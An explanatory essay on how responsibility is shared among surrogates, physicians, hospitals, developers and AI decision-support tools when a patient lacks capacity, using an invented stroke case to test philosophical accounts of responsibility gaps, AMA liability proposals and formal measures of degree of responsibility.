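# Distributed responsibility for ethical decisions, and whether machines can decide in a person's best interest

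## Who takes part in a decision about someone's good

When people cannot decide for themselves, others have to decide what happens to them. This comes up in care homes, courts and families, and most starkly in hospitals, where the choice may be whether to continue life support. Philosophers, lawyers and physicians have long argued over who should make such choices and by what standard. Software has complicated the argument, because some programs predict how a patient will fare, and researchers have proposed others that would estimate what the patient would have wanted.

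Ana is an invented patient, but the details of her case are common. She is 71, and a stroke has left her unconscious and on a ventilator. She left no written instructions about treatment. She lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice for oneself, so her daughter decides for her as her surrogate. The physician in charge works under a hospital policy on reviewing life support and consults a professional guideline on severe stroke. He also has a decision-support system, software that supplies forecasts, options or recommendations to whoever makes the decision. This one uses Ana's scans and records to forecast her condition in a year if treatment continues. It gives a 20% chance that she lives independently, a 35% chance that she survives with severe disability and a 45% chance that she dies.

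No single person decides whether Ana stays on the ventilator. Her daughter and physician take part, and so do the people who wrote the policy, the guideline and the software, most of whom will never hear of her. This is an example of distributed responsibility, in which several people, institutions and possibly tools share responsibility for one outcome.

Hospitals often face this situation. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 58 studies and estimated that 34% of patients in medical settings (95% confidence interval 25% to 44%) and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked the capacity to consent to treatment or admission. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, put the share at about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults when key decisions are due. Not all of these patients are in Ana's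 state. Delirium, for instance, can cause a temporary loss of capacity.

Clinicians often fail to recognise that a patient lacks the capacity to make a medical decision. *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a paper on training junior doctors, cites research in which 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and clinicians recognised this in only 42% of them. On those figures, about 15 in every 100 medical inpatients lack capacity without their clinicians realising it. This is partly because physicians commonly treat capacity as all or nothing, when it depends on the decision being made. For example, a patient too confused to weigh up surgery may still be able to say who should speak for her.

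Surrogates tend to be close family. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* studied 748 surrogates of intensive-care patients. Of these, 72% were the patient's child or spouse, and only half had ever decided for someone else before. A third of the patients died in intensive care, and 92% of those deaths followed a decision to limit life support. The study drew its families from a trial, so the share among all intensive-care deaths may differ. Six months later, 44% of the original patients were alive, and 60% of those survivors could manage basic daily tasks alone. That is roughly a quarter of all the patients, so Ana's 20% chance of independence is fairly realistic.

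### The steps of the decision

It helps to break the decision into steps, because different people take them.

| Step | What it settles | Who does it for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | What is up for decision, and when | The physician, because hospital policy calls for a review after ten days on a ventilator |
| Listing options | What the choice is between | The physician, drawing on the guideline |
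| Forecasting | How likely each outcome is | The tool, alongside the physician's own estimate |
| Valuing outcomes | How much each outcome matters | Mainly the daughter |
| Choosing | Which option to take | The daughter, with the physician's advice |
| Carrying out | What happens at the bedside | The nurses and the physician |
| Answering for the result | Who explains, and to whom | The physician and the hospital, and the daughter within the family |

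The early steps are easy to overlook, but they affect the rest of the decision. If the policy called for a review on day three, the daughter would face the question while she was still in shock and the physician knew less. The list of options matters as much. Suppose the guideline includes a time-limited trial, in which the team continues treatment for two more weeks and then reassesses. If the physician does not mention it, the daughter will think she has to choose between stopping now and continuing indefinitely.

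A forecast estimates how likely an outcome is. Deciding how much that outcome matters is a value judgement. We can't tell from the figures 20, 35 and 45 whether a one-in-five chance of independence is worth a larger chance of severe disability. Two daughters could accept the same forecast and make opposite choices without either being wrong about the facts. A separate question is whether Ana's daughter should ask what her mother would have chosen (substituted judgement) or what is best for her mother all things considered (best interest). The forecast also involves some value judgements, because its developers sorted survivors into two groups, independent and severely disabled. A woman who needs help washing but enjoys her grandchildren fits neither very well.

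It can even be hard to say whether the surrogate has chosen at all. Researchers who study advance care planning, in which people discuss their wishes before they fall ill, examined this question in *What Counts as a Surrogate Decision?* They had expected the answer to be self-evident but found that many situations were "far from clear-cut". This could happen with Ana if the physician says he would recommend stopping, the daughter nods, and the nurse writes down that the family has agreed. An observer could fairly describe that as the daughter's decision, or as the physician's decision with her consent.

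### Moderator, generator and decider

Operational research, which builds mathematical methods for practical problems such as planning delivery routes, divides a decision into three components, according to *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024). The moderator supervises the process and keeps it moving, from the moment someone notices a problem and turns it into a clear question. The generator analyses the data, builds feasible solutions and compares them, and the decider picks one.

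Each component can be wholly human, wholly automated, or mixed. If it is wholly automated, no person has a veto. If it is mixed, people and software may share the work equally, or either may do most of it. In Ana's case, the moderator would be human if the physician noticed that it was time to talk. It would be automated if the hospital's record system flagged every patient on day ten and booked the family meeting itself, and mixed if the physician could dismiss the flag. The generator is mixed, since the physician lists the options and the tool supplies the forecast. The decider is human. A mixed decider might be a default that takes effect unless someone objects in time.

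A human decider may therefore have less influence than the word "decider" suggests. If the record system prompted the question and software produced two options with a forecast for each, Ana's daughter would still be the decider, but she would be choosing between options that nobody at the bedside had proposed. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that the more a process relies on automation, the more trade-offs its designers have to make before they know anything about the case.

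The scheme fits Ana's case imperfectly. None of its three components covers carrying out the decision or answering for it, and none is dedicated to valuing outcomes. Some of the valuing happens in the generator, because comparing solutions requires a measure of what makes one better than another. This causes problems even for delivery routes. Bellenguez and colleagues observe that analysts usually score routes by distance or time, and rarely by whether the driver can stop for lunch where he likes. Ranking Ana's options by her chance of survival would similarly treat survival as what matters, with more at stake, and her daughter might never notice that anyone had chosen that measure.

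Their paper also names the roles people have in relation to the software. Decision-makers have the power to decide and use the software when they do. Analysts design the software. The other roles are the client who wants the process assisted, experts in the field, software publishers and the people whom the decision affects. Here the daughter and the physician are the decision-makers, the developers are the analysts, the hospital is the client, and Ana is the person affected and the only one with no say. Professional bodies also belong on the list. According to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, the American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, adopted policies in 2026 calling for physician oversight of AI in patient care. A hospital that followed these policies would have to keep Ana's physician involved however good the software became.

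### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several meanings, so people discussing a case like Ana's can easily misunderstand each other.

A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they contributed to it, whether or not they are to blame. If Ana dies after a nurse disconnects the ventilator, the nurse contributed to her death, and so did the developers if their forecast influenced the decision. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The role of Ana's physician requires him to examine her and explain the forecast to her daughter.

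Moral responsibility makes praise or blame fitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts share at least three conditions for it. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, must be able to know and consider the possible consequences, and must be free to act otherwise. If the developers had tested Ana's tool only on patients under 60 and kept quiet about it, a physician who passed on the 45% figure in good faith would have a strong excuse under the knowledge condition. The excuse would be weaker if he could have found out by asking.

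Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone entitled to ask. Ana's daughter can ask the physician why he recommended stopping, and he owes her an answer even if he did nothing wrong. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. If staff entered another patient's scans into the tool and Ana died as a result, a court might order the hospital to pay.

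Someone can be accountable for a decision without being liable for it. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argued that the search for someone liable tends to end once it finds a person to pay, which excuses everyone else. Accountability applies to everyone involved. In Ana's case, the hospital's insurer might settle the claim, and the developers might never explain anything to anyone. Physicians care a good deal about liability. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, respondents ranked seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI. Clear rules on liability ranked highest, with 31% putting them first.

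Of these five kinds, only causal responsibility clearly applies to the tool. Most philosophers agree that nobody can hold today's computers morally responsible. Bellenguez and colleagues go further and argue that responsibility cannot rest on an algorithm at all, because an algorithm is not autonomous, voluntary or conscious. If no person can fairly answer for a harm either, although someone ought to, there is a responsibility gap.

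Responsibility can mean blame for what has happened or a duty to see that things go well in future. Donald Gotterbarn, who writes on the ethics of computing, complained that his profession thought almost entirely about blame. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a programmer wrote code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. He solved the problem as set but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height, and it crushed a patient. Blame might be divided between the two, but Gotterbarn's point was that the programmer had a duty to think about the patient beforehand, whether or not anyone would later hold him to account.

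In Ana's case, the forward-looking duties are fairly mundane. Someone has to check that the tool's forecasts are accurate for this hospital's patients, and someone has to find out what Ana cared about before the meeting. Even if a hospital knows who it would blame for a bad forecast, it may not have assigned anyone to check the forecasts.

### Kinds of tool, and how many physicians use them

Ana's tool is a forecasting model, which estimates how likely various outcomes are. A preference predictor would estimate which treatment she would choose if she were able to. Funer and Hempeler describe designs ranging from statistical models built on large surveys to a language model trained on the patient's own emails and posts. They note that researchers have only begun to study whether such predictors are feasible.

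An ethics adviser would take a description of the case and return a judgement about what ought to be done. The philosopher James Moor distinguishes between several kinds of ethical machine. An implicit ethical agent has its makers' values built into its design, like a cash machine built to keep thieves out. An explicit agent works out what would be right from a model of ethics. A full agent could make ethical judgements and justify them much as a person does, and few philosophers think such a machine exists. An ethics adviser would have to be at least explicit. Ana's forecasting model is implicit, since its outcome categories reflect what its makers thought mattered.

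A general language model, like those behind chatbots, can attempt any of these jobs on request, though nobody designed it for Ana's case. An agent also takes actions, such as ordering a scan or changing a ventilator setting. It has delegated authority when it may act for a person without approval of each action.

In an American Medical Association survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, 72% named at least one way they use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. JUCM overstates the share of users by repeating the survey's headline figure of 81%, which includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains* (Hughes, 2026) cites a report by the company Doximity in which more than 65% of physicians used AI daily or weekly, for clinical or administrative work. By November, another survey had found that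 use surged over the year and that many physicians were using AI to make clinical decisions, despite concerns about its accuracy (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*).

Much of the AI use reported in the American Medical Association's survey was for paperwork, and only 17% of physicians used AI to assist with diagnosis. Tools that predict health risks and treatment outcomes, such as Ana's, were less established. Of the physicians who thought these tools relevant to their practice, 41% expected to be using one by the end of 2026. Families may also be bringing in their own tools. Three in ten physicians believed that most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said that most of their patients told them so. Ana's daughter could have described the case to a chatbot before the meeting without the physician knowing.

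The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, which rose from 13% of physicians in 2024 to 39% in 2026. In Ana's case, the physician would use such a summary when listing the options. If the summary left out the time-limited trial, he might never offer it.

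## How responsibility spreads across people, institutions and tools

Suppose Ana's daughter agrees to stop treatment without hearing of the time-limited trial, and Ana dies. A month later the daughter learns that the trial was an option, and she asks who is responsible. The physician relied on the summary. The company that makes the summarising software had told users to check its output against the original guideline. The hospital had bought a product that many other hospitals use. All of this may be true, but the daughter still has nobody to hold to account.

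The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge individuals by what each contributed and whether each had a good excuse. He rejected the common answers of blaming whoever is at the top, who may have had no way of knowing, and blaming the whole organisation, which treats the clerk who objected like the minister who signed. He also thought some popular excuses were weak, such as an adviser's claim not to be responsible because someone else acted on the advice. By the same reasoning, Ana's physician would not shed responsibility for recommending stopping merely because her daughter agreed.

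Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software contained errors, the designers had relied on it in place of mechanical safeguards, the manufacturer was slow to believe the first reports, and operators had grown used to cryptic error messages. Nissenbaum named three barriers to accountability besides many hands. People treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does.

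### Floridi's rule

Thompson's approach is to find people who contributed to a harm and have no good excuse. It is less useful when everyone behaved acceptably and the result was still bad. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposes a rule for such cases.

He starts with morally neutral acts, which carry no moral weight or too little to matter. Many such acts can add up to harm, though we tend to assume that the total is neutral too. In the tragedy of the commons, each farmer does no noticeable damage by grazing a few more animals on shared land, but together the farmers ruin it.

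Intention does not carry over to the combined effect either. If Alice means to cause *a*, Bob means to cause *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that Alice and Bob mean to cause *C*. Floridi thinks this explains why ethics has mostly neglected such cases. If blame requires intention, nobody can be blamed for an effect that nobody intended.

Floridi avoids this problem by starting with whoever or whatever the acts affect. He compares ethics to a kitchen, where we can pay attention to the cook, the cooking or the food. He also describes a simple machine, like the one that controls a vending machine, which moves between four states as it receives inputs. If we label one state good, one bad and two neutral, we can tell whether an input made things better or worse without knowing who pressed the button or why. The labels have to come from elsewhere, and Floridi deliberately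 leaves open which outcomes are good.

His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the outcome.
2. Trace the network of agents whose actions caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Use that responsibility to change behaviour and correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

To belong to the network, an agent must govern its own actions to some extent, interact with others and be able to learn from the results. Floridi thinks most humans and some artificial agents qualify.

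He borrows the idea of working backwards from an outcome from back propagation, the standard method of training neural networks. A neural network is made up of layers of simple units, and each link between units has a weight that sets how strongly one influences the next. During training, the network produces an output and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly (the derivative of the error with respect to that weight). It adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

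new weight = old weight − (step size × derivative)

In Floridi's analogy with back propagation, the agents are the units of the network, and society adjusts them with laws, codes of conduct and incentives. The analogy is loose because back propagation gives each weight its own correction, large for some and close to zero for others, whereas Floridi's default assigns everyone the same full share of responsibility.

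The default comes closer to strict liability, the legal rule that makes people liable for certain harms whether or not they were at fault. It commonly covers keepers of animals and makers of defective products. Floridi adapts the rule from law to morality and keeps responsibility with the individual agents rather than moving it to the network as a whole.

The last idea he borrows is common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement can create it. If all the agents know in advance that they will all be responsible, they may restrain themselves and each other, which may prevent the harm.

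Two Dutch court cases show that the default does not always apply. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side. When a third joined a pair, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because any of them could easily have fixed the problem. The law also allowed three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth tied up next to them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

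Floridi introduces the override for agents who can show that they were not involved. The boat example extends it to agents who were involved, since the violation required all four boats. The first three were excused because it would have been so hard for them to prevent or undo the violation. Floridi later suggests making responsibility proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome, which would turn the difference between the two cases into a general principle.

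One objection is that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for something they neither intended nor could have prevented. He accepts that this is sometimes true and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he thinks announcing the rule beforehand partly makes up for the unfairness, because people can then adjust. He concedes that adjusting is harder for some people than for others, since a successful executive, for example, can oppose a bad policy or resign over it more easily than a junior employee can.

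Another objection is that nobody would run a society this way. Floridi replies that we already hold chief executives and ministers responsible for mistakes they knew nothing about, and that his rule would spread the same treatment less crudely.

He takes the risk of excessive caution more seriously. Some cyclists might never ride in pairs, and people might avoid useful projects for fear of being held responsible. He suggests incentives, something like insurance for reasonable risks, and extra individual blame for anyone who is reckless.

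### Testing the rule on Ana

The case of the missing time-limited trial is a poor test of Floridi's rule, because leaving out that option may itself be a fault. A fairer test would be a case in which everyone behaves reasonably.

Suppose the developers trained Ana's tool on the records of past stroke patients. Many of those patients died because their families agreed to stop treatment, and the tool treated these like any other deaths. Its forecasts were therefore too pessimistic for patients whose treatment continued. It put Ana's chance of living independently at 20%, but her true chance was 35%. Nobody had noticed the problem. The hospital made its usual checks, the physician reported the forecast accurately, and the daughter thought hard before agreeing to stop treatment. A nurse disconnected the ventilator, and Ana died.

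Floridi's rule is hard to apply because someone must first establish that the outcome was bad. That depends on what was good for Ana, which the rule does not define. A 35% chance of independence might have changed the daughter's mind, or she might have judged that her mother would still not want to risk severe disability.

It is also hard to say where the network ends. It includes the developers, hospital, physician, nurse and daughter, and it seems to include the families of earlier patients, whose decisions shaped the records. The tool itself belongs only if it can learn from what happens, and many medical tools do not change after release.

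By default, Ana's daughter is as responsible as the people who built the tool. Few of us would accept that. The Dutch cases offer an alternative, which is to consider how easily each party could have prevented the error. The developers could have separated patients who died despite treatment from those who died after it stopped. The hospital could have compared forecasts with results, and the physician could have asked how the tool counted deaths. The daughter had no realistic way to discover the error. By this test, most of the responsibility moves to the developers and the hospital, some stays with the physician, and almost none stays with her. The override then determines nearly all of the allocation, and the default mainly ensures that everyone has to explain their part. Researchers who want to say how much each party contributed need numerical measures, which Floridi does not offer.

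His rule is more useful for the institutions in this case than for the family. The developers and the hospital will deal with many more patients like Ana and can learn from her death, while her daughter may never face such a decision again. Telling families about the rule could even do harm. A cyclist who worries about being held responsible can ride alone and lose very little, but a daughter who fears full responsibility for a death may keep treatment going for months, and her mother would bear the consequences.

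### The responsibility gap

Floridi would have everyone answer even if nobody was at fault. Andreas Matthias came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), where he argued that there are harms for which no one can fairly answer. His concern was machines that learn. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

- **Control:** People can fairly answer for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee it well enough and influence it.
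- **Learning:** A machine that learns from experience changes the rules it follows, so neither its makers nor its users can fully foresee or control what it does.
- **No other candidate:** The machine cannot answer for itself, and no one else is left who could.
- **Demand:** If the machine harms somebody, someone ought to answer.

If all four hold, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias thought society could avoid it by giving up machines that learn, but considered that unrealistic. He also thought traditional ideas of responsibility could not close it.

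The learning premise fits some tools better than others. If Ana's tool stopped learning before its release, its workings may be hard to understand, but they do not change, and the developers can test the tool on thousands of past cases. Even if a tool keeps learning on the ward, someone controlled the decision to put an unpredictable machine there, much as an owner controls the decision to let an untrained dog off the lead.

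Daniel Tigard challenges the control premise in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process with several parts. We may judge what an act reveals about someone's character, ask them for their reasons, or sanction them. These practices have different requirements, so one may be appropriate even when another is not. Ana's daughter could ask the developers to explain how they counted deaths and insist that they fix the error, even if none of them could have foreseen it. Tigard also thinks our practices can be extended to new technologies.

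This narrows the gap but may not close it. The daughter might receive a full explanation, an apology and compensation, and still feel that someone deserves blame. If blame is the only thing missing, Tigard can reply that she was never owed it, since nobody did anything blameworthy. Matthias's defenders would have to explain why a harm without wrongdoing calls for more.

Christian List disputes the claim that there is no other candidate for responsibility. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he points out that we already hold non-human agents responsible. A company can have goals, form judgements and act on them through its own procedures, and we blame and fine companies as well as the people in them. List thinks an AI system could in principle qualify similarly if it could recognise moral considerations, make judgements about them and control its actions. Until then, he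 suggests, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone has agreed to accept liability.

The comparison with companies works well for Ana's hospital, which can investigate her death, change its policy and pay compensation. Her forecasting tool can do none of these things. It has no view about whether its categories are fair, and it could not respond to the daughter's complaint. List's argument therefore closes the gap in her case mainly by assigning responsibility to the hospital and the developer's company. Whether a more capable system could be a responsible agent is a harder question, and philosophers also dispute whether a decision-maker needs a personal stake in the result.

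In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps. He considers choices in which every option sacrifices something important. People may pretend that one option is clearly right, accept the burden of choosing, or hand the choice to somebody else. Each approach has drawbacks. Accepting the burden can cause lasting guilt, and handing the choice to another person just passes the guilt to them. Handing it to a machine avoids this problem because a machine feels no guilt.

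If a system decided for Ana's daughter, she would be spared the memory of agreeing to her mother's death. But she might also lose the chance to speak for her mother, and she could have nobody to ask for an explanation. Separating blame from accountability would help. A hospital could tell a family that no one will blame them, and still name a physician who has to explain the decision. The daughter would then get much of the relief that Danaher values and still have someone to ask.

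### The nearest human

Organisations often find someone to blame, even if that person had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and the people who built it.

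One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel went out because the system had signaled the valve to close. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, and they later received much of the blame. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, but automation had given them little practice at that kind of flying.

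Matthias describes harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, whereas Elish describes somebody being blamed unfairly, which may hide the fact that others were also responsible. An organisation worried about a gap can easily create a crumple zone by putting a human nominally in charge. Ana's hospital might require the physician to approve every forecast before the family sees it. If he has two minutes and no access to the training data, his signature gives the hospital someone to blame but does very little to protect Ana.

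The human is still responsible for his own errors. If Ana's physician saw that the tool had loaded the wrong scan and said nothing, he would deserve blame. Elish's argument applies to the part of the outcome he could not have influenced.

### What falls between the analyst and the decision-maker

The physician's position is difficult partly because other people made important choices long before he met Ana. Bellenguez and colleagues describe this as a split between analysts, who design the software, and decision-makers, who use it. Analysts work on the general case and must settle the rules in advance, because their software has to give the same recommendation whenever the inputs are the same. Decision-makers know the individual case, including details that never reach the software. Bellenguez and colleagues compare this knowledge to Aristotle's practical wisdom, which people acquire through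 experience and cannot fully write down as rules.

Some matters don't clearly belong to either side in this division of labour, so each side may assume that the other is responsible, and then nobody deals with them. A teaching case from the legal scholar Michelle Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, shows how this could happen. A hospital uses a tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes. It alerts the nurse if the predicted risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is 25% or more. Before the hospital introduced the tool, nurses screened patients by observation and with a simpler calculator at the start of every shift.

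A patient's predicted risk might stay at 20% while he looks worse by the hour. The analysts may have assumed that nurses would keep watching patients below the threshold, while the nurses may have assumed that no alert meant a patient was fairly safe. Both assumptions are understandable, but together they leave the patient unwatched. Ana's case has a similar weak point, because the developers could expect physicians to adjust the forecast for unusual patients, while the physician could expect the tool to have done so already.

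Discussion between developers and users helps, though Bellenguez and colleagues doubt that it can settle everything. Once many hospitals share a tool, its developers can consult only a sample of users or work from imagined ones. Users also disagree about how to handle difficult cases, and some join the profession after the design is finished.

Bellenguez and colleagues also suspect that relying on such tools causes "ethical deskilling", in which experienced decision-makers get less practice at thinking through hard cases and newcomers may never learn how. Problems with the model then go unnoticed, because people see each case mainly through the model's own categories. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it. If they are right, a hospital cannot count on physicians to catch what developers miss, because using the tool gradually weakens their ability to do so.

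Giving decision-makers more freedom would preserve their skills, but they would need time to explore options outside the software, which would remove some of the speed that made it attractive. They might also use their freedom in ways the analysts had tried to prevent. For example, a physician who can easily override bad forecasts can also discard good ones.

### Human and machine as one decider

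Some philosophers think it is a mistake to draw a line between the person and the tool. The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argued in *Beyond the Skin Bag* (2009) that the agent who performs an action often includes both people and technology. On his view, this extended agent is morally responsible, because the human could not have acted in the same way alone. Ana's physician and his forecasting tool would then be one decider.

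The view is partly right about how people work, since the physician may be unable to say how much of his confidence comes from his own examination and how much from the tool. If he had seen a different forecast first, he might have read the same scan differently. Dividing that judgement into separate shares for him and the tool would be rather artificial.

But somebody has to answer the daughter's questions and correct the fault. The tool cannot join the physician in apologising, and if the forecast was wrong, only the tool needs recalibrating. To respond usefully, the hospital would have to consider the two separately again. The ethicist Sven Nyholm offered a more practical account in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He accepted that humans and machines can collaborate, but argued that the humans who supervise the collaboration and can change or stop it are responsible.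 Floridi also allows hybrid agents, such as a team that works through a software platform, but insists that faultless responsibility stays with each agent in the network.

Another test comes from List's conditions for group agency, under which a company counts as an agent because it has stable procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. A stroke team with a written protocol, regular meetings and a shared tool might meet that standard, but a physician who glances at a forecast on his way to a family meeting probably would not. The hybrid view is therefore more useful for describing how some decisions are made than for settling who should answer for them, which courts and regulators have to do.

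### How the American Medical Association divides liability

In the United States, the American Medical Association (AMA) has proposed a framework on liability for clinical AI, released on 29 October 2026, that splits responsibility between physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the framework covers decisions, actions and failures that involve AI in care, and builds on AMA guidance about how organisations should govern these tools.

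AI vendors, health systems and physicians have distinct duties to prevent harm, and the AMA wants each to be accountable for its own part. It argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control, as Vaidya (2026) explains in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Elish makes a similar point about blame falling on the nearest human.

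Two weeks later, the AMA called for state and federal laws to put this approach into effect. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, sets out what it wants:

| Party | What the AMA wants |
|---|---|
| Physicians | Protection from liability if an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended |
| AI companies | A legal duty to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data |
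| Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors | Responsibility for harmful errors if they require the use of a particular product |

Under these proposals, the developer would be mainly responsible for the too-gloomy forecast, provided that Ana's physician used the tool as intended. If the hospital required him to use it, the hospital might also be responsible. The physician would bear more responsibility if he had used it on a kind of patient it was not designed for. The AMA also worries that physicians may be unable to check recommendations that look plausible but rest on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis.

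Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to mitigate the harm. He told TechNation that this would often be the developer, the vendor, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology. The Dutch court reasoned similarly about the boats. An earlier AMA policy put more emphasis on developers, describing them as best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, according to MedTech Dive. The 2026 framework gives health systems a larger role.

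Contracts can undo such a division. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses, for example if a patient sues. A vendor with enough bargaining power can make the hospital or the physician promise to cover claims about the vendor's own errors. Bruce reports that the AMA's framework targets vendors' indemnity clauses. This fits the framework's principle, because such a clause moves the cost of an error away from the company that could have prevented it.

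An article on the physicians' website KevinMD (2026) criticised vendors whose terms put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician, and called for "real indemnification" from the companies. Vendors may resist giving broad indemnities, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*. Other contract terms can also shift liability away from vendors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case is an example of what Nissenbaum described nearly three decades earlier as ownership without liability.

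One objection is that the AMA's scheme shields the physicians the AMA represents. Bettelheim's headline calls it a "liability shield", and in a document on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA supports apportioning liability in a way that "limits physician liability for AI errors and performance issues". The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians, has taken a very different position. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that the federation's principles would make the physician solely liable for harm to a patient from the use of these tools.

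The objection has some merit. A physician who faces no claim has less reason to question a forecast, and he is often the last person able to stop a mistake. Patients could also find it harder to get compensation. Ana's daughter might have a fairly simple malpractice claim against a physician, but against a developer she could have to prove a fault in a model that nobody can easily inspect, and she would have to win before compulsory insurance helped her.

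Making the physician solely liable is worse, though, because he cannot retrain the tool or see its test results. The threat of a lawsuit gives him a reason to avoid the tool or document his caution, while its developers have little reason to improve it. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, told Law360 he was surprised that the medical boards emphasized physicians so heavily. He thought hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and he pointed to developers as well.

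The AMA's condition that physicians use a product "as intended" could answer much of the objection if it requires them to check the inputs they can see and speak up when a forecast conflicts with their examination. Ana's physician would then keep a duty he can carry out. If the condition only requires following the instructions, he could repeat an implausible forecast without any risk to himself.

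None of this determines who will look for errors before they hurt someone. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well their systems perform. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, has urged the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The agency oversees only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device, so it has no authority over some of the AI that hospitals use.

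## Measuring each party's share

The American Medical Association wants developers, hospitals and physicians each to answer for their own part in a harm, but someone still has to work out how large each part was. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed formulas for this. Some test whether a single outcome would have changed if one party had acted differently. Others measure how closely a person's actions follow a machine's output over many decisions.

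### How close a vote came to mattering

Suppose the hospital refers Ana's case to an ethics committee of five, which decides by majority, and all five vote to stop treatment. Under the simplest test of causation, an act causes an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it. By that test, no member caused the decision, because the committee would still have voted 4 to 1 to stop if any one member had switched sides.

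The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, get around this by letting other things change before applying the test. A vote counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some other arrangement of the votes. The degree of responsibility then measures how far away that arrangement is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on this person's act. If no set of changes would do this, the degree of responsibility is 0.

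After a 5 to 0 vote, two other members would have to switch, making the count 3 to 2, before a given member's switch could reverse the result. So *k* is 2, and each member has a degree of 1/3. After a 4 to 1 vote, *k* is 1, and each member of the majority has a degree of 1/2. After a 3 to 2 vote, any member of the majority could reverse the result by switching, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1, while the two dissenters have 0.

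The degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. The five members' degrees add up to 5/3 after the unanimous vote, and the majority's add up to 3 after the close one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) says that the degree "does not act like probability at all". So a court could not use it directly to divide a bill for compensation.

The result also depends on how we describe the case. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Billy's throw is not a cause, although his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if her throw becomes decisive only when we imagine that Billy didn't throw. It is 1 if we may hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit. Chockler and Halpern suggest excluding unrealistic scenarios, such as a perfect throw that misses, which returns her degree to 1/2. Two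 investigators could agree on everything that happened in Ana's case and still reach different numbers for her physician.

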